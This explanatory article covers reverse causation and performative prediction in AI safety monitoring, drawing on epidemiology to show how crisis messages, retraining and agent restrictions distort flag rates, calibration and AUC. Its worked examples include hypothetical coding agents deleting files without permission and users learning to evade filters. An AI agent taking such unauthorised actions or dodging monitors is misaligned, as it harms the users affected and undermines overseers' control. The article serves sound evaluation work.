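# Reverse causation in AI safety monitoring: measuring a risk when the model is changed in response to it

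## How an outcome can change the signal that is meant to warn of it

AI safety monitoring tracks measurable signs of how likely an AI model is to cause harm. Developers and outside evaluators count the conversations that an automatic filter flags, score models on tests of dangerous behaviour, and log each time a safeguard activates. Reverse causation can make these measurements misleading, because the harm, or an early stage of it that nobody has yet recorded, changes the measurement meant to warn of it. Epidemiologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in research on drugs. Doctors prescribe drugs to people who already feel ill, so a drug that relieves the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease can look like the cause of the disease. Much the same can happen when a chatbot shows a helpline number to a user in distress, or when a company retrains a model after an accident.

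The monitored signal is what the evaluator measures to learn about a risk, such as a flag rate or a test score. The outcome is the harm that the signal should indicate, such as an injury to a user or an unauthorised action by an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools). A response is anything that people or the model do because of the risk or an incident, from a careful reply to a user in danger up to a retraining, a filter, a restriction or a withdrawal. One event can fill two of these roles. For example, a crisis message, which offers a distressed user a helpline, is a response, but it is also a signal if an evaluator counts crisis messages to estimate how many users are in danger.

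### Four explanations of one correlation

Suppose an evaluator finds that injuries follow flagged conversations more often than unflagged ones. The flagged behaviour may be causing the injuries. If the filter flags conversations in which a model gives dangerous instructions, and some users act on those instructions, then fewer people will be hurt if the model stops giving them. Most evaluators have this explanation in mind when they set up a filter.

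The outcome may also cause the signal. For example, a user who has already hurt herself tells the chatbot, and her words trigger the filter. If a hospital records the injury the next morning, the filter's flag appears to come before the injury. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Married people are happier than unmarried people, but we can't tell from that comparison alone whether marriage makes people happier or whether happier people are more likely to marry.

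A third factor can also produce both the warning signal and the outcome. Severe depression, for example, can lead the same person to write alarming messages and later to injure himself. Bulbulia illustrates this with smoking, which yellows the fingers and causes cancer. Scrubbing smokers' hands would not lower their cancer rates. Similarly, a developer who makes the alarming messages disappear without helping the depressed user does little to reduce his risk of injuring himself.

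The remaining explanation is selection, where the link comes from how cases entered the data set. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, 100 of the 10,000 end in harm, and flags and harm are unrelated, so that 10 conversations have both. A review team examines every conversation with a flag or a harm report, 1,090 in all. Of the 1,000 flagged conversations, 1% ended in harm. All 90 unflagged ones did, because the team reviewed unflagged conversations only if they had a harm report. Within the reviewed set, the flag therefore looks like near-perfect protection, though it has no connection with harm. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* describes the general form of this bias, in which the analyst restricts the data to cases that share a common effect of two variables, and the restriction creates a non-causal association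 between them.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites two studies, from MIT and from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence, mainly because of the most isolated participants. This correlation has at least four possible explanations. Heavy use may isolate people, isolated people may turn to chatbots, something else such as a bereavement may cause both, or the studies may have attracted an unusual mix of volunteers. The paper argues that a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and the user's cognitive biases reinforce each other's effects. That is plausible, and two of its authors report similar dynamics among their own patients, but neither the correlation nor the clinical impression shows how much influence runs in each direction. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show this either. *I Just Don't Want to Be a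 Burden* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, states that its cross-sectional design leaves the order of distress, AI use and reported outcomes unknown.

### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram makes each explanation explicit enough to dispute. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from A to Y means that changing A would change Y. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* points out that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow means there is a direct effect in at least some cases, whereas a missing arrow means there is no direct effect in any case. The diagram does not show the size or shape of an effect.

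The four explanations look like this when the signal is a flag:

| Explanation | Diagram | What removing the flagged behaviour would do to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The signal's source causes the outcome | flag ← dangerous reply → harm | Reduce it |
| The outcome causes the signal | harm → flag | Nothing |
| A third factor causes both | flag ← user's depression → harm | Nothing |
| Selection links them | flag → review ← harm | Nothing |

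A chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) makes A and C correlated unless the analyst conditions on B, which means holding it fixed, either by comparing only cases with the same value or by adjusting for it in a statistical model. For example, yellow fingers no longer predict cancer among people who all smoke. When two arrows meet at one variable (A → B ← C), that variable is called a collider, and the path makes A and C correlated only if the analyst conditions on B. The review team in the example above conditioned on a collider by looking only at reviewed conversations. Conditioning on something further downstream of the collider has a similar effect, so an analyst who studied only the conversations discussed in the team's weekly report would introduce a weaker form of the same bias.

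Data alone will rarely show which diagram is right, because many diagrams fit the same correlations. For disputed cases, Bulbulia advises publishing several diagrams and running a separate analysis for each. *Association Between Alzheimer Disease and Cancer With Evaluation of Study Biases* takes roughly this approach. It sets out seven diagrams for the observed correlation between the two diseases: one in which cancer influences Alzheimer disease, one in which an unknown factor causes both, and five in which some bias creates the appearance of a link. It then judges the existing studies against those diagrams. An evaluator who finds a worrying correlation between flags and injuries could do the same in an afternoon, before running any statistics.

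Feedback looks like a problem for this method, because the arrows in a causal diagram may never lead back to their starting point. No event can cause itself. Most real processes do contain loops, however, and Bulbulia's solution is to draw a loop as a sequence of dated events. For a monitored model the sequence runs:

1. risk → incident
2. incident → response
3. response → changed model
4. changed model → new signal
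5. changed model → later risk

Dating each measurement separates the signal taken from the original model from the signal taken after the model was changed in response to an incident. Without dates, "risk" and "signal" would each be a single variable, with causal arrows running both ways between them. Suppose the flag rate is high before an agent deletes files without permission in the first week of March. The developer retrains the agent in the second week, and the flag rate is very low in the third and fourth. A monthly table will pair the incident with a low flag rate, so the filter will seem to have missed the danger. A weekly record will show that the high flag rate came before the incident and the low rate came after the retraining.

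The sequence also shows that the new signal does not cause the later risk. Both depend on the changed model. They will agree if the retraining altered the underlying behaviour, but they can differ if it altered only what the filter detects. When the response does work, the old warning can look mistaken because the incident it predicted never happens, which is known as the treatment paradox.

### Responses within a conversation and across versions

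The fastest responses happen during the conversation itself. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 hotline in the United States. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan active conversations with its chatbot Claude, and displays a banner with sources of human support when the classifier detects a possible need. In both cases, the system's behaviour changes in response to the user's state.

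Sometimes the user's state determines which model replies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said it was beginning to route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said it was doing this because its reasoning model applies safety guidelines more consistently. An evaluator who sorted the logs by model would therefore find a higher proportion of distressed users under the reasoning model, and might mistakenly conclude that it was more harmful.

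Other responses take weeks or months and change the model for everybody. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an update to the default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65–80%, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't measure injuries. The update creates a break in any series of flag rates that runs through October 2025, because the readings before and after it come from models designed to behave differently.

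The two levels allow different comparisons. Within one version, a classifier misses some users in distress, so the same week's logs include both people who saw the safeguard and people who did not (although, as the crisis-message example will show, the two groups may differ in other ways). A new default model reaches nearly everyone at about the same time, so an evaluator can only compare before and after, and the effects of anything else that changed in those weeks, such as press coverage or the school calendar, are mixed in with the model's. The levels also interact. Installing a router or lowering a classifier's threshold is a change across versions, but it makes responses within conversations more frequent, so crisis messages can jump because of the developer's decision even if nothing has changed among users.

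### A crisis message that seems to cause harm

In an invented set of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 involve a user at risk. A crisis message appears in 80% of the conversations with at-risk users and in 1% of the rest. Among at-risk users, harm follows in 3% of conversations with the message and 5% of those without it, and we assume the message causes this difference. Among other users, harm follows in 0.01% of conversations with or without the message.

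| Conversations | Number | Cases of harm | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at risk, message | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| User at risk, no message | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Other user, message | 990 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Other user, no message | 98,010 | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| All with message | 1,790 | 24.1 | 1.35% |
| All without message | 98,210 | 19.8 | 0.020% |

Fractional case counts are expected values. The message prevented some harm. Of the 800 at-risk users who saw it, 24 came to harm, compared with the 40 who would have without it. But an analyst who sees only the last two rows will find harm about 67 times as frequent after a message (1.35% divided by 0.020%, before rounding) and could conclude that the message causes it.

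The ratio is so large because users at risk account for 45% of the conversations with a message and 0.2% of those without. If the message had no effect, the ratio would be about 111. The message's benefit lowers it to 67, but nobody can see that benefit from the 67 alone. To bring the ratio down to 1, the message would have to cut harm among users at risk from 5% to about 0.03%, a reduction of more than 99%, which hardly any safeguard could achieve.

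A more accurate trigger can make the message look worse. If the message reached only 0.1% of the other users instead of 1%, the ratio would roughly double, to 133, while the expected number of people harmed stayed the same. The ratio also depends on the share of users at risk, and the 1% in the example is high. According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That figure is a share of weekly users, not of conversations, so it isn't directly comparable, but using 0.15% instead of 1% would lower the ratio to about 29, even though the message would help each user at risk as much as before. Measuring that help requires comparing users with the same risk, which requires some record of who was at risk before the message appeared.

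### Confounding by indication, protopathic bias and strict reverse causation

The crisis-message example, as constructed, is a case of confounding by indication. In medicine, an indication is the reason for giving a treatment. When that reason also predicts a bad outcome, the treatment looks harmful because it goes mostly to people already at high risk. More mothers die after caesarean than after vaginal delivery, in large part because obstetricians operate when a pregnancy has become dangerous. In the crisis-message example, being at risk raises the chance of the message and, separately, the chance of harm. The causal diagram is a fork, and the message can appear before any harm has begun.

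In a second version of the story, the user has a history of depression and is also already in the crisis that will end in injury tonight. The first sign of that crisis is the wording that triggers the message. Epidemiologists call the resulting error protopathic bias. In the classic statement, *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies*, it arises when a doctor prescribes a drug for an early sign of a disease that nobody has yet detected. Its example was oestrogen and cancer of the lining of the womb. About 10% of the oestrogen users in one study said that their physician had prescribed the hormone for uterine bleeding, and in another study seven of 23 users had received it for bleeding before their cancer diagnosis. Bleeding can be a symptom of that cancer, so the disease may well have led to these women's prescriptions.

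In strict reverse causation, the outcome has already occurred before the warning signal appears. For example, a user takes an overdose, tells the chatbot, and sees a crisis message at 10 p.m. The hospital records the injury at 3 a.m., so the message appears to have come five hours before the harm. The early, unrecorded stage of an outcome is part of that outcome, which is why protopathic bias counts as a form of reverse causation and confounding by indication does not.

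To tell the cases apart, an evaluator can ask whether the message would still have appeared if the process that ended in harm had never begun. It would have if a user with a long history of depression mentioned it in passing, which is confounding by indication, but not if the user's wording was the first sign of the crisis. Timing can also help distinguish the cases. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a strong association between painkillers and advanced prostate cancer, especially among people who had taken the painkillers for only a short time. This pattern would be expected if men were taking painkillers for pain from tumours that had already spread to the bones. If the link between crisis messages and injuries were confined to the first day or two after the message, an evaluator should suspect that the crisis was already in progress, and could leave out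 the readings closest to the injury (a lag).

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras, 2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias in drug studies; 32.5% mentioned confounding by indication and 3.4% mentioned protopathic bias, which the review classifies as selection bias. In a letter, *Indication bias or protopathic bias?*, Faillie (2015) discussed a study of painkillers and miscarriage in which women may have taken the drug for the early pains of the miscarriage itself. The study had called this "indication bias", but Faillie remarked that many readers would have expected "protopathic bias". One reason for the confusion is that the same timing problem can bias a study in several ways. *Causal diagrams for disease latency bias* (Etminan, Rezaeianzadeh and Mansournia, 2024)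 shows that measuring an exposure after symptoms start but before diagnosis can cause bias through four mechanisms: reverse causality, unmeasured confounding, selection and mediation. A label alone therefore tells readers little about how the bias arose, but they can check a report that gives the causal arrows with dates.

*Reverse causation bias* (Øland, Ranch and colleagues, 2024) used simulation to estimate how large the error can get when there is no true effect. It studied tacrolimus, an ointment doctors use for eczema when the usual steroid creams fail. Earlier work had raised the possibility that tacrolimus causes a rare lymphoma of the skin. Early lymphoma can look like eczema but responds less well to steroids, so patients with a misdiagnosed lymphoma are more likely to move on to tacrolimus. The team, based at the drug company LEO Pharma, simulated populations of four million people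 in which neither treatment affected lymphoma. In the main setting, doctors recognised only a quarter of lymphomas at the outset, and 25% of the misdiagnosed patients switched to tacrolimus, against 5% of those who really had eczema. The median hazard ratio, which compares the rate of new lymphoma diagnoses under the two treatments, was 3.09, although the true value was 1. The result was statistically significant in 99.7% of the simulated studies.

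The bias came from the gap between the two switching rates. When 40% of the misdiagnosed patients switched, the median ratio rose to 5.43. When 20% of the true eczema patients switched as well as 25% of the misdiagnosed, it fell to 1.14. These figures depend on inputs based partly on expert opinion, so they do not establish what happened in any actual study of tacrolimus. The same mechanism can apply to a chatbot that first offers an ordinary supportive reply and hands over to a stricter model when the user does not calm down. The stricter model is a second-line treatment, and it receives the cases in which the first reply failed.

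### When the reading no longer stands for the risk

Even an analyst with the right diagram can go wrong if the signal has lost its measurement validity, meaning that it has stopped measuring the risk it is named after. A "suicide-risk flag" is a valid measure of suicide risk only to the extent that flags and risk are correlated, and the correlation can be weak from the start. Anthropic's classifier also reacts to fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so a count of its banners includes some people who are writing fiction. The count also leaves out some users who received help, because Claude may present crisis resources in its replies instead of in a banner.

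A response can further weaken the connection between the signal and the risk. Suppose the developer in the invented example lowers the classifier's threshold, so that the message reaches 2% of users who are not at risk instead of 1%. The number of messages rises 55%, from 1,790 to 2,780, even though no one's state of mind has changed, and the share that reach a user at risk drops from 45% to 29%.

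The harm can directly distort the measurement of the warning signal. *Assessing risk of bias* classes this as systematic measurement error when the outcome influences how researchers record the exposure. This would happen if staff reread the logs of injured users after an incident and added flags that the filter had not raised. Surveillance bias can also distort the record of harm. Drug-safety researchers use this term for watching one group of patients more closely and so detecting more side effects in it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of trial staff who guess from a telltale side effect which patients are on the real drug. Similarly, users who follow a crisis message to a helpline are more visible than users who close the window, so their injuries are more likely to be recorded.

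A reading can also remain valid for one risk while losing its value for another. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts because people act on it. The paper distinguishes a covariate shift, where the mix of incoming cases changes but each case means what it did before, from a concept shift, where the relationship between a case's features and its outcome changes. Its example of a concept shift is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whom a model marks as likely to be readmitted. If the care works, the same features no longer lead to readmission. Similarly, suppose a better-written crisis message reduced harm among the at-risk users who see it from 3% to 1%. Injuries among the 800 at-risk users who saw the message would fall from 24 to 8, but the filter would still produce 1,790 messages.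 That number would be as good a count of users in apparent distress as before, but it would not reflect the fall in injuries.

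## Deciding which risk the signal should measure

A better crisis message can prevent injuries without changing the number of flags, so an evaluator has to decide whether the flags should measure the harm that would occur if nobody responded, the harm that occurs with present safeguards, or the harm that a response prevents. Each is a possible estimand, the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. A monitor that estimates one well can be badly wrong about the others.

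### Three targets and the decisions they serve

Suppose a developer rents out a coding agent. Every Monday a monitor gives each customer's agent a score, the probability that it will delete files without permission in the next 30 days. If the score is above a threshold, the developer restricts that agent by requiring a person to approve each deletion. Let Y = 1 mean that an unauthorised deletion happens within the 30 days, and let X stand for what the monitor knows on Monday, such as last week's flags and the agent's permissions. A superscript on Y shows what the developer does. Y⁰ is the outcome if nobody restricts the agent, Y¹ is the outcome if the developer restricts it on Monday, and Yˢ is the outcome if the developer follows its present safeguards.

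| Target | Probability | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the response | P(Y⁰ = 1 given X) | Whether to introduce, keep or remove the restriction |
| Risk under present safeguards | P(Yˢ = 1 given X) | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable to customers |
| Effect of the response | P(Y⁰ = 1 given X) − P(Y¹ = 1 given X) | Which agents should get a scarce response |

The ranking of agents can depend on what the signal measures. Suppose requiring human approval would lower a database agent's risk from 40% to 38% and a document agent's risk from 20% to 5%. The database agent is more dangerous, but a company with only one human approver should assign her to the document agent, where approval reduces risk more.

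Estimating a risk under a stated course of action is called prediction under interventions. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, list what such an estimand must specify: the population, the moment of prediction, the intervention options, the outcome with its time horizon, and the predictors. The intervention options need the most care. In the paper's example, a hospital predicts at the start of labour whether mother or child will come to serious harm within 72 hours. The paper distinguishes four courses of action: a caesarean at once, vaginal delivery whatever happens, vaginal delivery for now with a later caesarean if doctors would usually perform one, and a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal.

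The developer has the same four options for the coding agent: restrict it on Monday, leave it unrestricted for all 30 days, leave it alone on Monday but let the incident team step in later as usual, or restrict it as soon as it collects five flags in a day. "The risk if we do nothing" could refer to the second option or the third. The risk will be lower under the third if the incident team is effective.

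Since the developer decides again every Monday, the estimand also has to account for earlier readings and responses. For repeated decisions, Luijken and colleagues define the risk for a case that has not yet had the outcome, given all its earlier readings and responses, under a stated plan from now on. They add that frequent predictions make a short horizon more reasonable. If the developer can change its mind in a week, a forecast that assumes no restriction for a month describes a plan the developer is unlikely to follow.

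### Asthma and the treatment paradox

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows what can happen when people mistake one estimand for another. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan, which was to treat patients with a low predicted risk at home and admit the others to hospital. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, but in the past these patients had often received intensive hospital care, which had worked. If the hospital had sent them home because of their scores, they would probably have done worse than the model predicted.

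The model had estimated the risk of death under the hospital's existing care, but the plan required an estimate of the risk at home. The case also illustrates the treatment paradox. Doctors had good reason to worry about pneumonia patients with asthma, but because they acted on that worry, asthma looked harmless in their records.

A developer can create the same kind of record. If it always restricts agents with access to customer databases at the first sign of trouble, its logs will contain few deletions by those agents. A monitor fitted to the logs will give such agents low risk scores, and someone will eventually propose letting them act without human approval.

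Adding the response to the statistical model as a predictor doesn't solve this. The PREDICT study in New Zealand used records from over 400,000 people to predict cardiovascular disease over five years, and its predictors included blood pressure medication. For a woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that the likely reason is confounding by indication, since earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, lead to both the medication and the disease. Fitting the model only to people without medication would give roughly the same misleading 8%, because those people differ from the woman who is wondering whether to stop.

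This misuse is common in medicine. A review of models for patients on heart-lung bypass machines found that all 58 studies included only patients who received the therapy, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it. A chatbot study would make the equivalent mistake if it used conversations without a crisis message to estimate what would happen if the developer switched the message off.

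A response that starts after the prediction causes a less visible error. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) discuss it in *Invited Commentary* under the name "treatment drop-in". QRISK3, a score that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during those ten years, so a patient may get a low score because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is considering. Similarly, an agent that the incident team restricted on day 10 enters the 30-day record as having done no harm.

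### How refitting can switch off a safeguard that works

Now suppose the monitor starts out correct and gives a score of 30% to 1,000 agents that each have a 30% risk without the restriction. The developer restricts every agent with a score above 20%, which halves their risk. Over the next 30 days, 150 agents delete files without permission instead of 300.

An analyst who compares the scores with the outcomes finds a predicted risk of 30% and an observed risk of 15%. The monitor appears to predict twice the actual risk, so the analyst refits it to the new data, and it now predicts 15%. Because this is below the threshold, the developer lifts the restriction, and the risk returns to 30%.

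| Round | Score in use | Restriction | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | On | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | Off | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | On | 15% |

The score is wrong in every round if the analyst judges it by the outcomes that follow, even though each refit matched its data perfectly. The original 30% was a correct estimate of the risk without the restriction, and the refitted 15% was a correct estimate of the risk with it. The mistake was using the 15% to decide whether the restriction was necessary.

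Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this procedure naive updating. They compare it to flu vaccination. After a successful campaign the measured risk of flu is low, and someone who looks only at that number could conclude that the vaccine is no longer needed. Their analysis covers responses that grow smoothly with the score. Let h(z) be the risk after the developer responds to a score of z. Because higher scores prompt stronger responses, h falls as z rises, and exactly one score z₀ satisfies h(z₀) = z₀. If each refit is perfect, each new score is h of the previous one. If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores do not settle unless they start at z₀, and eventually alternate between two values. If small changes in the score have only small effects on the risk, the scores converge to z₀.

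The theorem doesn't cover a response as abrupt as the 20% threshold. At that point h jumps from 30% to 15%, so no score leads to the same score again, and the alternation never stops.

In a smoother version, the developer chooses how many kinds of deletion need approval. If the reduction in risk is proportional to the score and reaches one half at a score of 30%, then h(z) = 0.30 − 0.5z, and successive scores are 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, approaching 20%. At a score of 20%, the observed risk is also 20%, so refitting doesn't change the score. An auditor would see a stable monitor with accurate predictions. But the risk without the restriction is still 30%, so a developer who removes the approval step believing the risk is 20% will see 50% more incidents than it expected.

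Naive updating can also make a better monitor look worse. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the method for fitting the score improves from one round to the next while measured performance declines. They warn that an organisation might therefore reject a good update.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the old score and the response it triggers, and add the new score alongside them. In the example, the developer would keep restricting agents according to the original 30%, and would treat the refitted 15% as the risk that remains after the restriction. That remaining risk could justify a further safeguard, such as automatic backups, but would never be a reason to lift the restriction. Liley and colleagues call this strategy successive adjuvancy and analyse it in a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed. They note that the total burden of the responses may become arbitrarily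 large, since responses are added but never removed.

### Performative prediction

The loop between a score and the risk it changes is a case of performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formulated in general mathematical terms in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be the parameters of a predictive model, here the monitor. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases and outcomes come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when someone deploys the model with parameters θ and people act on its predictions. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ.

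If ℓ(Z; θ) is the error the model makes on a case Z, which includes both its features and its outcome, then the performative risk is the average error on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

"Risk" here means average prediction error, not the risk of harm. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the distribution that this model produces, so retraining returns the same model. The monitor that settled at 20% is stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in θ changes D(θ) only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

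*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on D(θ). It proves that an online algorithm converges to stability, however the distribution responds, if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the extra error compared with the best single model in hindsight. In the threshold example, the scores of a monitor that learned in ever smaller steps would hover around 20%, with the restriction in force about two-thirds of the time. The observed risk would also average 20%, so the scores would be right on average, but agents would go unrestricted in about a third of rounds for no good reason.

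Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model need not be optimal, using the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, a risky type of case has a 70% chance of the outcome before any prediction influences it. Higher predictions raise that chance, as when a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it expects to default. The stable model predicts 75% for this type, and the outcome then occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model, which has the lowest error, predicts 83%, and the outcome occurs 77% of the time. It overpredicts, but its error is still lower because it pushes the chances towards 0% or 100%, where outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who chose monitors purely by their prediction error could therefore end up with one that raises the risk of harm.

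D(θ) is general enough to cover almost any reaction, which makes it hard to estimate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower version in which a prediction can change a case's outcome but not which cases arrive or their features. The probability of the outcome is then a function p*(x, ŷ) of the case x and its prediction ŷ. For example, a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and gives them extra help. The prediction can change whether a pupil graduates, but not her past test scores.

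For the agents in the worked example, p*(x, ŷ) is 30% if ŷ is at most 20%, and 15% if ŷ is higher. So a score of 15% leads to a risk of 30%, and a score of 30% leads to a risk of 15%. Both scores are wrong by 15 percentage points, but the higher score leads to half as much harm. Kim and Perdomo describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. They show that a single predictor can support the best decision for many different goals, including contradictory ones, if it is trained on data in which predictions were assigned at random.

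A monitor can rely on p*(x, ŷ) when the response is an approval step applied to one agent because of that agent's score, as long as customers go on using the agent as before. It requires the full D(θ) when a developer retrains the model for everybody because of flags in a few accounts, since each customer's risk then depends on other customers' scores. It also requires D(θ) when users learn which wording triggers a flag and start to avoid it.

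Even D(θ) assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys extensions in which the reaction builds up over time, which is more realistic for users who have already learned to evade an earlier filter. It also reports no known work that has measured a distribution map, the function from models to distributions, by deploying one model after another in the real world. Experiments in this field use synthetic data, or real data to which researchers have added an invented reaction. The theory therefore shows an evaluator that oscillation and misleading stability are possible, but offers little evidence of how strongly actual users or developers react.

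### A harmful monitor can still rank cases well

An evaluator who knows that a response will make the predicted percentages inaccurate may prefer to check discrimination, the monitor's ability to tell cases that end in harm from those that don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent that deleted files scored higher than a randomly chosen agent that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

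*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the AUC can hold steady or rise while the response does harm. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It fits a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better than before.

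Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that some self-fulfilling models are also harmful, meaning that one group of patients does worse than before. The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the feature the model uses each have only two values, so the feature divides patients into two groups. It also assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment, and that afterwards they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, which some patients exceed and others don't. Finally, the mix of patients must stay the same, and in each group the outcome must be possible but not certain.

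In the version relevant to a monitor, the outcome is bad and the developer restricts high-risk agents. Suppose half of the agents have a 30% risk without the restriction, the other half have a 10% risk, and the monitor distinguishes the two groups. After deployment, the developer restricts only the high-risk half. The table shows the effect on overall harm and the AUC in four invented cases.

| Before the monitor | Effect of restriction on risk | Overall harm, before → after | AUC, before → after |
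|---|---|---|---|
| No agent restricted | Halves it | 20% → 12.5% | 0.66 → 0.56 |
| No agent restricted | Raises it by half | 20% → 27.5% | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| Every agent restricted | Halves it | 10% → 12.5% | 0.64 → 0.56 |
| Every agent restricted | Raises it by half | 30% → 27.5% | 0.68 → 0.72 |

A restriction could raise the risk if customers got tired of approving deletions and gave the agent an administrator's account instead. If no agent was restricted before, the AUC would then rise from 0.66 to 0.72 because the high-risk agents had become more dangerous. Someone who saw only the AUC would mistake this for a success.

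When the restriction works, the AUC drops to 0.56 whether the developer had previously restricted all of the agents or none. If none were restricted, the monitor led the developer to restrict the agents that needed it most, but if all were, it led the developer to lift the restriction on low-risk agents, whose risk rose from 5% to 10%. An evaluator therefore has to know what the developer did before the monitor existed to interpret the fall in AUC. If no agents were restricted before, the AUC may have fallen because the developer acted on the predictions and prevented the harm, and withdrawing the monitor for poor performance would bring that harm back.

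It is less clear how often a monitor would be both harmful and self-fulfilling. A medical model that selects high-risk patients for treatment can be both only if the treatment harms those patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that regulators mostly approve treatments that trials have shown to help on average. Such a treatment can still harm a subgroup, and harmful self-fulfilling models did occur in their simulations when they kept only treatments with an average benefit. A developer can restrict an agent without any trial, so an evaluator has less reason to assume that the restriction helps. The theorem also doesn't cover the most likely situation at an AI company, where staff were already using their own judgement to restrict some agents and not others before the monitor was introduced.

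### If the predictions stay accurate, the response did nothing

The second result is about calibration. A monitor is calibrated if 30% of the agents it scores at 30% go on to delete files, and likewise for every other score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that was calibrated on the historical data and whose threshold leads to treatment for some cases but not others. They prove that it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of case, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect.

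Let μ₀(x) be the risk for cases of type x before deployment and μ₁(x) the risk afterwards. If the same score is calibrated both before and after deployment, it equals both μ₀(x) and μ₁(x), so the two risks are equal. The difference between them is the change in the treatment policy for type x multiplied by the effect of the treatment on type x. This product is zero only if the policy for type x did not change or the treatment has no effect on type x.

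In the agent example, a monitor that correctly predicts 30% both before and after its deployment has either led to no new restrictions or imposed a useless approval step. The other monitor appeared to overpredict twofold, as it should when a restriction works. A developer that requires its monitors to stay calibrated after launch would reject a monitor whose restrictions work and keep one that has no useful effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise a similar concern about the draft guidance on medical AI from American and European agencies, which recommends monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance.

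Miscalibration does not prove that a restriction helped. If the restriction backfired, the observed risk would exceed the prediction, and a change in customers' behaviour unrelated to the monitor would also break the calibration. A monitor can also stay calibrated when a restriction works, if the underlying risk changes at the same time. Suppose a new trick for hijacking agents doubles the unrestricted risk to 60% in the same month that the restriction halves it. The observed risk is 30%, exactly as the monitor predicted, although the restriction prevented 300 incidents among 1,000 agents. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that the risk with and without treatment stays the same for each type of case.

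Comparing agents with low and high scores can help explain why agents delete files less often than predicted. If unrestricted agents, those scoring below 20%, still delete files about as often as predicted, while agents scoring above 20% do so half as often as predicted, the restriction is the more likely explanation. If the scores are too high across the whole range, something else has probably changed.

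### The objection that nobody can observe the risk without a response

A critic could reply that the risk without any response is purely hypothetical. Once the developer acts on every score, nobody sees what the restricted agents would have done without the restrictions, as Liley and colleagues acknowledge. Customers also use only the agent with the approval step, and their chance of losing files is 15%. On this view, an evaluator should report the 15%, which anyone can check against the incident log, rather than the 30% risk without a response, which no one can verify.

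The critic is right that a customer choosing between two products needs the risk with each product's safeguards in force, so publishing only the unrestricted risk would give her the wrong number. An evaluator needs the risk without the one safeguard under discussion and with the others still in place. The developer could actually remove that one safeguard. "Without any response" is too vague to specify this, because it could also describe an agent with no approval step, filter or safety training, whose risk is of little interest here because nobody plans to sell it.

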